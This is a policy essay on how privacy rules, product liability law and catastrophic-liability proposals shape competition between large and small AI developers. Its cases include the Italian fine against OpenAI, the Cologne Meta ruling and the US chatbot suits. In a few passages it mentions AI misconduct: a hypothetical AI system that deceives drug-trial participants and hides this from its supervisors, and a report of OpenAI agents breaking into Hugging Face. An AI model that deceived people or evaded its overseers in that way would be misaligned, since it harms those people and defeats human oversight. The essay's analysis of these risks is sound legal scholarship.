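Starting an app or a web tool was cheap. About 200,000 new apps appeared in Google's store every quarter in 2016 and 2017, whereas the OECD counts only a few dozen developers of language models. Legal costs high enough to close a small app would hardly matter to a frontier developer, so the finding that a third of apps left the market cannot be used to estimate how many frontier developers a privacy law might drive out. The finding is more relevant to AI applications, many of which are sold as apps and have equally small budgets.

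The cloud study is a more useful comparison because it separates data from computing. Data made up 23% of the combined cost of the two in the average firm, but the share is probably much lower for a frontier developer. If it were 5% (also a hypothetical figure), a 22% increase in the cost of data would raise the combined cost by about 1%.

But this applies only to a law that makes data more expensive, and a law that makes some data unavailable could do far more damage. Demirer and colleagues found that firms could not easily replace data with computing. A 10% rise in the relative price of data reduced the data firms used per unit of computing by only 3% to 4%. AI developers may be more flexible than these firms because they can generate synthetic data.

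The way websites chose their suppliers under the GDPR probably carries over best to AI. A hospital or bank that sends personal data to an AI model also has to worry about what the supplier does with it, and may prefer a large developer for much the same reason that websites kept Google. This could shift revenue toward the leading developers without removing any others from the market. The effect might be smaller for AI because a business that has built its software around a single model would have to replace it, whereas the average website used more than four advertising suppliers at once and could drop one without much trouble.

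The investment findings are harder to apply to frontier AI, where a few very large rounds matter most. A count of venture deals gives a seed investment the same weight as one of Anthropic's multibillion-dollar rounds. If fewer early deals did lead to fewer frontier developers, it would take years to find out.

Two studies concern AI itself, though neither is about frontier models. Venkatesan, Arunachalam and Pedada found that the GDPR lowered the average return that companies earned on AI acquisitions, but raised the return when they used the AI for customer service or cybersecurity. Frey, Presidente and Andres, cited by CNIL, found that privacy regulation redirected AI innovation, with a net effect on AI patents that may be statistically insignificant.

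Current data are too imprecise to show whether the GDPR concentrated frontier AI as much as it concentrated web advertising. The concentration index for web advertising rose by 88 points in the first week. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power alone could move the index for the five leading AI developers by more than 200 points.

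## Privacy law applied to model training

The websites and apps in the GDPR studies mostly handled data about their own visitors. A developer that scrapes the web collects data about millions of people who have never dealt with that developer. The GDPR covers both, but several of its duties are easier to meet for a company that knows whose data it has and can contact those people.

### From a scraped page to a trained model

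Suppose a developer scrapes a local newspaper's website. The articles name a shop owner and quote a doctor, and readers have left comments under their own names. All of this is personal data even though it is public, so the developer needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for copying it. Consent is one, but no developer can ask everyone mentioned on the web. Developers therefore often rely on legitimate interest, which lets an organization use personal data without consent if its reasons are good enough.

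In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how the legitimate interest basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer's interest must first be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot can qualify. A footnote lists EU copyright rules among those that can make an interest unlawful, so a developer that infringes copyright may also lose its legal basis under privacy law.

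The use of personal data also has to be necessary. A developer fails this test if it could achieve the same purpose just as well with less personal data, or none. The developer then has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the data. This depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not prove that people could expect it. If people's rights outweigh the developer's interest, the developer can add safeguards, such as skipping sites that object to scraping or replacing names and email addresses with fake ones.

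People keep some control even if the developer passes all of these tests. Anyone can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the developer then has to stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In some circumstances people can also demand erasure. The developer can delete the text before training, but afterward whatever the model learned from it is spread over billions of parameters, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. The developer can train a new model without the data, at great cost, or filter the model's answers, which hides the information without removing it.

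Whether a finished model still counts as personal data depends on how easily someone could extract such data from it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extraction is insignificant, which is a demanding standard. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) lists experiments in which researchers extracted training data from models including GPT-4, Llama and Claude, and reports that extracted data have included personal contact details. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document its defenses and the attacks it tested, and the cost of doing so is largely fixed.

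Regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine or, in serious cases, an order to delete the model. A business that uses another developer's model also has to check that the developer trained it lawfully, in more detail when the risk is higher. This gives cautious customers another reason to prefer an established supplier. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful.

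### The fine in Italy and the ruling in Cologne

The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but does not decide any company's case. Italy's privacy regulator had already pursued a case against OpenAI. In March 2023 it ordered the company to stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, and the service returned about a month later. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the regulator alleged that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models, had failed to report a data breach and had no system for checking users' ages.

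A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had raised ten objections, but the court considered only the first. The trade publication PPC Land explains that the court ruled only that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, without finding the company innocent. Any further appeal would go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. After three years, the case had not settled whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. OpenAI could easily have paid the €15 million fine, which is about what it plans to spend on compute every three hours in 2026.

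In June 2024, Meta told Facebook and Instagram users that it would train AI on their content, then paused at the Irish regulator's request. In April 2025, it announced a narrower plan covering adults' public posts and users' conversations with its AI assistant. A consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, to stop the training. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the organization argued that Meta could hardly retrieve the data once it had used them.

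The court refused on May 23, 2025. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, when the court balanced the interests, it considered that the posts were already public, that Meta had removed identifying details from the training data, and that users could keep their posts out, for example by making them private. heise online's *Cologne ruling* adds that Meta may train on sensitive information that users have shared on its networks, such as health data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

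Meta began training four days later. The Cologne ruling is final, but only for that emergency application, and another court could reach a different result after a full trial. A Dutch foundation filed a second application in Schleswig-Holstein a month after the training began, and the court dismissed it in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent enough.

Pesch, a law professor, thinks the Cologne court relied too heavily on weak evidence. The court relied on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had published the night before the hearing, which said Meta could go ahead with certain safeguards but cited no provision of the GDPR. It also relied on informal statements from a Meta manager. These are good reasons not to read the ruling as a general approval of AI training. Meta has still gone ahead, and a regulator in Hamburg that had planned to intervene dropped its plan after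 the ruling.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would add an Article 88c to the GDPR. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the article would confirm legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for training, testing and validating AI systems. People would have an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. The law firm Osborne Clarke doubts that companies could always honor this right, because an employer that uses chatbots as routinely as email could not keep one employee's data out of them.

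The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first opposed the new article and then accepted a version of it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April 2026 draft in which the Council rejected it. The law firm Noerr criticized a plan to move the article's substance into a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force. But the position the Council agreed on October 21 includes the rule again, as Article 88bis.

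Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that, under the Council's text, developers would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. The GDPR's existing right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training sets could contain sensitive data only by accident. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This last duty could be very hard for developers of open-weight models to meet, because they cannot filter answers on other people's computers and may be giving third parties the data by publishing the model.

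None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

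The Austrian campaign group noyb strongly opposes the change, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. This seems overstated, because the balancing test remains. But noyb is right that the listed safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. A developer that already relies on legitimate interest would mainly gain greater certainty that a court will accept that basis.

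### A platform and a startup

A platform with 300 million European users and a startup with none might both want to train a general-purpose model under the current rules. The startup would have to scrape or buy its data.

| Duty | Platform using its users' posts | Startup that scrapes or buys |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about the training | Can send an email or a notice in its app | Has no contact details for most people |
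| Show that people could expect it | Easier, because users know the company | Harder, because some people don't know their data are online |
| Show that it needs the data without consent | Harder, because it could ask its users | Easier, because it can't ask |
| Respect objections before training | Excludes the person's account | Has to find the person in the dataset |
| Erase data after training | Very difficult | Very difficult |

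The platform has an advantage in three of these five duties. The EDPB notes that a company with a direct link to people can inform them more easily, which affects what they can reasonably expect. It also warns that indiscriminate scraping can seriously affect people unless the developer adds enough safeguards. The startup could publicize its plans through the media, but few of the people concerned would notice.

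The third row is the exception. The EDPB says that the available alternatives may depend on whether a company has a direct relationship with the people in its data. It cites a 2024 ruling in which the EU's highest court pointed out that a Dutch tennis association could have asked its members before disclosing their data to sponsors. By the same reasoning, Meta could have asked its users, but the startup could not have asked strangers. However, the Cologne court accepted that Meta needed large volumes of data and did not require it to get consent.

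All but the smallest developers can afford to handle objections. Suppose 20,000 people ask the startup to remove their data, and each request takes half an hour of work at €40 an hour. That would cost €400,000, which a startup with €100 million could afford but one with €5 million might not. Replacing names in the dataset before training could reduce the number of requests. An order to delete a finished model would be a much greater threat.

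The platform's main advantage is probably its data, which include captioned photos and the recordings users have asked its software to transcribe. A startup may be able to scrape some public posts, but it has no access to private conversations. Pesch reports that, under Meta's objection form, the company may train on users' conversations with its AI features unless they object, and on private messages that someone in the chat has shared with its AI.

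Social networks now share this first-party advantage with some AI developers. OpenAI had no mass-market product before ChatGPT in late 2022, but it can now learn from its users' conversations what people ask for and where its models fail. The advantage therefore also helps developers that started before the law was clear. A newcomer can gain it too, but must first build a model that people want to use.

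The Omnibus could help both companies, which may explain why its critics and supporters each claim to defend small firms. EAIF (2026), speaking for European AI startups and small businesses, complains that the legal bases for developing AI are unclear. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, replies that the change would mainly benefit companies that have collected massive amounts of data. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, similarly argues that the Commission's proposal would add legal uncertainty, which large firms can handle better than small ones.

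A clear rule on training with public data would help companies with few lawyers most, so the startups have the better argument there. noyb has the better argument about private data, because permission to train on old messages would not help a company that has none. A rule limited to public data would give newcomers the clarity they want without making the platforms' private archives more valuable.

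Another part of the Council's text, a new Article 25a, could help buyers of data. Data in which codes have replaced people's names would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify those people. A startup could then buy coded customer-service transcripts and train on them without needing a legal basis under the GDPR. A developer that also has a copy of the open web might find it harder to show that it can't work out who the customers are.

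### Burdens on the largest firms

Some parts of EU law burden large platforms more than startups. The Irish regulator fined Facebook €1.2 billion for sending personal data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million for sending it to China. Neither case was about AI training, and Facebook's fine was only about 1% of Meta's revenue the previous year. But regulators are more likely to notice a platform with 300 million users than a startup, and their demands can delay the platform's products.

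Meta began training on European users' data around one year later than planned, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. It had postponed an earlier EU launch when the Irish regulator asked for more information. In 2024 Meta withheld from companies based in the EU its new Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation in general.

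These delays slowed large firms in Europe but did not keep them from building better models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, more than a month before it started training on European users' posts. The delays temporarily reduced competition at home for smaller European developers such as Mistral AI, but startups that wanted to build on Meta's newest open-weight models had to find another supplier.

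Competition law limits how platforms can use their data. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids designated "gatekeepers", such as Meta, from combining personal data from different core services without users' consent. Wojtas and Mecklenburg, in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*, identify compliance with this rule as one of the main questions in the Cologne case, because Meta planned to train on posts from both Facebook and Instagram. The court found no violation. According to Digital Policy Alert, it reasoned that Meta was not linking one user's data across the two services.

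Under the Cologne court's interpretation of "combine", the limit hardly affects model training, since a developer seldom needs to know that a Facebook post and an Instagram photo came from the same person. If another court interpreted the word more broadly, Meta might have to ask users for consent before putting posts from both services in one training set. That requirement would reduce Meta's first-party advantage without affecting the startup, which is not a gatekeeper.

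### What surveys and investment figures show

Much of the evidence on AI startups comes from groups that want lighter regulation. EAIF warns that startups may move to more permissive countries or delay their products, but it represents companies that would benefit from looser rules. ICLE's *A Europe Fit for the Age of Startups*, a white paper from a research group critical of the EU's digital rules, cites a survey by the payments company Stripe in which 83% of startups said policymaking favored established companies. The question was about EU policy in general, so the result is weak evidence about privacy law.

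The same white paper quotes figures from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness that show American companies receiving 61% of global funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Draghi partly blames regulation, but also high energy costs and fragmented capital markets. Privacy law alone also can't easily explain why China's share is larger than the EU's, because China has had a strict privacy law since 2021.

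The most direct evidence is a survey of AI startups by researchers at Boston University and New York University. The Reason Foundation's *GDPR and constraints for AI startups* reports that about 70% of the startups had created a new role to deal with the GDPR, 63% had diverted resources to it and about three-quarters had deleted data. Smaller firms were more likely to say the law had affected them. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, wrongly says the GDPR always requires consent, but it did not conduct the survey.

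The survey predates ChatGPT, and most of the firms were far too small to train a frontier model. It also relies on the startups' own reports and does not show whether the deleted data would have improved their products. The finding about new roles is probably the most useful for comparing small and large firms, because one privacy specialist is 5% of the staff at a company of 20 people, and more than 65% of the companies surveyed had fewer than 50 employees.

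## Product liability and which firms it reaches

When an AI product injures someone, several companies may be involved. A clinic might offer its patients an app that one company built on another company's model, and any of the three could end up paying.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a patient asks the app how to come off a seizure drug and is injured by following a schedule that was much too fast. A negligence claim would depend on how carefully the company tested its product, and most of the evidence about that is in the company's own files. A product liability claim avoids that question, but the patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

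A model that answers a million questions well and one badly is harder to call defective than a bottle that explodes. In design cases, American courts usually ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a safer design was practical. The patient might have to show that a filter would have blocked the bad schedule without making the app useless. Causation is also hard to prove, because the same question can get a different answer the next day, and the developer may have replaced the model since. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that such features put claimants at a systematic disadvantage.

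### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes some of these difficulties. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 (corrected from December 9 in the original text). Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that outsiders can follow. If it fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

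The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury.

The presumption most useful against AI companies helps claimants who, even after disclosure, would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link because the technology is so complex. They have to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but that may be hard when its own engineers only partly understand the model.

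These rules apply to firms of every size, but some will be harder on small ones. A large developer can assign lawyers and engineers to a disclosure order, while a startup with ten employees might have to stop work on its product for weeks. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a startup can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the research on a known danger.

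Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model at any time, so the developer will rarely be able to use this defense. An update that substantially changes a product also makes it a new product, which could bring a model released before December under the new rules.

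### Harms the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They can't claim for property used only for work, data used for work, or money lost without any covered harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its agent causes.

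This limits what the directive can do about dangerous capabilities. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive even if OpenAI had been very careless, though it could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

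A manufacturer is also exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service. The directive therefore does little about accidents during testing, when a new capability may first cause harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes this as part of the renewed European debate over liability.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove negligence by the makers and users of AI systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. The center-right replied that the AI Act was enough.

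Stanciuc also mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The framework would at first apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would burden large firms more than startups. That would change as cheaper models gained the same skills, which could take less than a year.

### How many countries are ready

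An EU directive generally binds people and companies only after each member state has written it into national law, and the deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that three states had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

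At least one more country, Germany, has finished since. It published its law on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), which adds that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the proposed starting date is January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Until a late country acts, someone injured there will mostly have to rely on the old rules.

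The national laws will also differ a little. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so a claimant might need to show only that proof would be difficult. Finland will also continue to disallow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect. Claimants may prefer to sue in such countries. A developer that sells across Europe would then have to prepare for the strictest national law, which costs a small firm proportionally more.

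### The American chatbot cases

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The first important ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia filed the suit in 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot, its founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders.

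In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the chatbot's messages. This distinction may be hard to apply because the most dangerous thing about a chatbot's design can be what it tends to make the chatbot say. Conway was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution.

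She also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app, which could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued for negligence and product liability. They alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that the teenager misused the service and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

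Many more suits followed. Seven families sued in November 2025 (AI Frontiers, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, 2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

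Two recent suits against OpenAI go beyond mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. In the other suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss that suit, saying it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

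The Florida State case is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities because the victims were not using the model. If developers are not liable to people whom their users attack, product liability will give them little reason to prevent users from planning cyberattacks or making weapons. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a customer's deliberate crime, so OpenAI's argument is stronger here than in a case where a model's bad medical advice harmed its user.

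### Bills that would change developers' liability

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

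The RISE Act would leave more of the loss with the professional who relied on the model. It could help small developers, since writing the documentation would usually be cheaper than defending a lawsuit. The AI LEAD Act would expose all developers to more claims, but it would also settle whether software is a product, a question a startup can't easily afford to litigate.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Another California law lets people injured by certain violations of the state's rules on companion chatbots sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would go further by making developers liable for some injuries to people who never used the model, even if the developers had been careful. The bill would address the main gap in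 the Florida State case.

### Who pays along the chain

The directive is more definite than US law about who is liable when several companies contributed to a product.

| Company | Is it liable to the injured person under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Developer that sells access to a model | Yes, if a defect in the model made the app defective |
| Company that builds and sells the app | Yes, even if the defect was in the model |
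| Company that sells the app under its own brand | Yes, as if it had made the app |
| Company that substantially modifies a model and resells it | Yes, unless it proves that the harm came from a part it didn't affect |
| Clinic or shop that only uses the app | Usually not, though it could still be negligent |

The exception in the fourth row may be almost useless to a company that fine-tunes a model before reselling it, because fine-tuning can change the model's behavior even on subjects that the new training data did not cover. Someone who replaces a car's brakes, by contrast, can show that the airbag was untouched.

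The injured person can demand the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others. Suppose a court awards the patient €2 million because both the model and the app were defective, and the developer and the app builder were equally responsible. If the builder has only €500,000, the patient will collect from the developer, which can recover at most €500,000 of the €1 million the builder owes it. The developer then bears at least €1.5 million, or three-quarters of the loss, although it was only half responsible.

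But contracts can reverse this. A company can't limit by contract what it owes an injured person, but companies can usually agree between themselves who bears the loss. Software suppliers commonly cap what they owe a business customer at about a year's fees. If the builder could pay the patient in full, and its contract capped the developer's share at €50,000, the builder would bear the remaining €1.95 million.

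This could push builders toward large suppliers, much as copyright indemnities do. Even without an indemnity, a rich supplier gives the patient someone else to sue. But a large developer can also more easily insist on a low cap on its liability, and its copyright indemnity may not cover injuries. A startup that badly needs customers might offer better terms, though it couldn't honor them after a large award. Nobody appears to have measured how much liability affects builders' choice of model.

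The directive includes one concession to small suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may waive its right to recover losses from that firm. A firm is small if, counting closely connected companies, it has fewer than 50 employees and either its annual turnover or its total assets are no more than €10 million. A startup with 40 employees and few sales could qualify even if investors had just given it €100 million. But the manufacturer has to agree to the waiver, and if it can choose between suppliers, it may prefer a larger firm that does not ask for one. Even with a waiver, an injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

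Lawsuits may also burden the largest companies most, because lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. Google was a defendant in *Garcia* even though Character Technologies ran the chatbot, and most of the later suits are against OpenAI. But OpenAI would face many of the claims even if lawyers ignored its wealth, because ChatGPT has so many users.

A rich developer that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes may raise prices for small builders, require them to carry insurance or refuse to serve them in risky fields such as medicine. These measures could drive small builders out of the app market even if the developer pays most of the damages. However, the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the builder's instructions. For example, if the builder had supplied the wrong dosage table, the builder alone would be responsible.

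### What the open-source exemption covers

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to use would normally be exempt. Non-profit organizations are usually exempt too, unless they charge for the software or, in most cases, collect personal data in exchange for it.

Many open-weight developers will probably not qualify for the exemption. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared code that anyone may freely use, change and pass on. A developer can publish a model's weights without its training code, or under a license that restricts who may use it, as Meta has done with Llama. Meta also releases models as part of its business, and under the directive a product can be commercial even if it is free. A small company that gives away a model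 to attract customers for its paid services would have the same problem. Januschewsky, who builds software in a small Austrian business, doubts that even a free tool on a company's website would be exempt.

The exemption therefore depends on whether the supplier is acting as a business, regardless of its size. It protects researchers and volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing, but does little for a startup trying to compete with OpenAI.

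It can also make exempt models less attractive to build on. If a company puts a volunteer's model into a commercial app, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. In the €2 million example, the builder would have to pay the whole award itself. Some builders will therefore choose a commercial supplier. Others will accept the risk because open models are cheaper and let them keep using a version they have tested, whereas the supplier of a hosted model might change it.

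Commercial open-weight developers may still face less liability than closed ones. A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model but can't install it on other people's computers, and the directive excuses a manufacturer when installing a security update is beyond its control. Someone who removes the model's safeguards and redistributes it commercially may become liable as the manufacturer of a new product. A claimant could reply that a model whose safeguards are so easy to remove was defective from the start. No court has yet ruled on that argument under the directive, but claimants have a reason to make it, because the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or have no money.

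## Damages larger than a developer can pay

OpenAI could afford to lose most of the chatbot suits. But if one of its models helped someone shut down a power grid or start an epidemic, the damages could exceed everything the company owns. A developer that can't pay the full damages is judgment-proof. Its victims or taxpayers would bear the rest, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster.

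Fixed legal costs usually hurt small firms most, but liability for very large harms can hurt large firms more, because a small firm has fewer assets to lose.

### How liability can favor a small firm

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss for which its developer would be liable. The expected harm is $100 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets could lose the full amount, so it would spend up to $100 million to remove the risk. A developer with $1 billion in assets can lose only that, so it would spend at most $1 million.

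If removing the risk costs $50 million, only the large developer will do it. The small one can spend the money it saves on chips or lower prices. Without liability, neither would pay to remove the risk, so here the law raises the large developer's costs and gives its riskier competitor an advantage. A large company could try to get the same advantage by moving its most dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

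*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental law. One study it cites, by the economist Judson Boomhower, examined a requirement that oil and gas producers in Texas insure against environmental damage. The producers became more careful, but the smallest ones left the market and the largest produced more. A similar rule for AI might improve safety but also increase market concentration.

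The example overstates the problem for a promising startup, because its owners would lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If investors value the company at $10 billion, although it has only $1 billion in assets, they would want it to spend up to $10 million on removing the risk, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm.

Trout thinks other problems matter more than a shortage of assets, especially the race between developers. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Even as a guess, this is a good reason not to expect too much from remedies that only make more money available for victims.

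### Losses that no developer could cover

Trout tests whether developers could pay $20 billion, which is about the most insurance any company can buy. In mid-2025, Google and Microsoft clearly could, while Mistral AI and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to raise more money from investors, who might have been too worried to provide it. Anthropic could now pay from the $131 billion it has on hand, although it has also committed to spend enormous sums on compute.

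The worst cases are far larger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. If a developer with $500 billion in assets had a 0.1% chance of causing another $16 trillion loss, the expected harm would be $16 billion. Because the developer can't lose more than its assets, its own expected loss would be only $500 million, about 3% of the expected harm. Merging four such companies would raise that share to about 12%, so a more concentrated industry would still be unable to pay for most of the damage. If a disaster killed everyone, the developer would pay no damages, because no one would survive to sue.

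### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants, so each receives another $20 million.

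A newcomer could comply with this rule, since it would owe nothing before launch. A near miss could still bankrupt it, but near misses are more likely than catastrophes, so the threat of damages would affect small developers too. If the chance of the drug trial incident were 5% (another invented figure), a developer that could pay the full award would expect to lose about $100 million, and a startup with $1 billion would expect to lose $50 million. The large developer's incentive would be only twice the startup's, compared with 100 times in the first example.

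But US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times the actual harm. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout adds that courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. However, if the jury in Weil's example had estimated the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. An investor in a startup would find that uncertainty hard to plan for.

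Weil accepts that the method fails if developers don't expect near misses. Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely, according to a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of the proposal.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an affordable policy or its investors supplied enough capital to cover the risk. This would be a much greater obstacle for a newcomer than the punitive damages, because the newcomer would have to pay before earning anything.

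### Compulsory insurance with a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) extends the insurance idea, using nuclear power as the model. Frontier developers would have to pay for a defined class of catastrophes even if they had been careful, but only up to a cap, and they would have to insure against that liability. Nobody else would be liable to the victims.

Insurance can restore a judgment-proof developer's reason to be careful. If the 0.1% risk in the first example were annual, an insurer that understood it perfectly and offered full cover would charge either developer at least $100 million a year. Both would then pay $50 million to remove the risk and avoid the premium. The startup would lose its advantage. It might also have to close, because $50 million is 5% of its assets.

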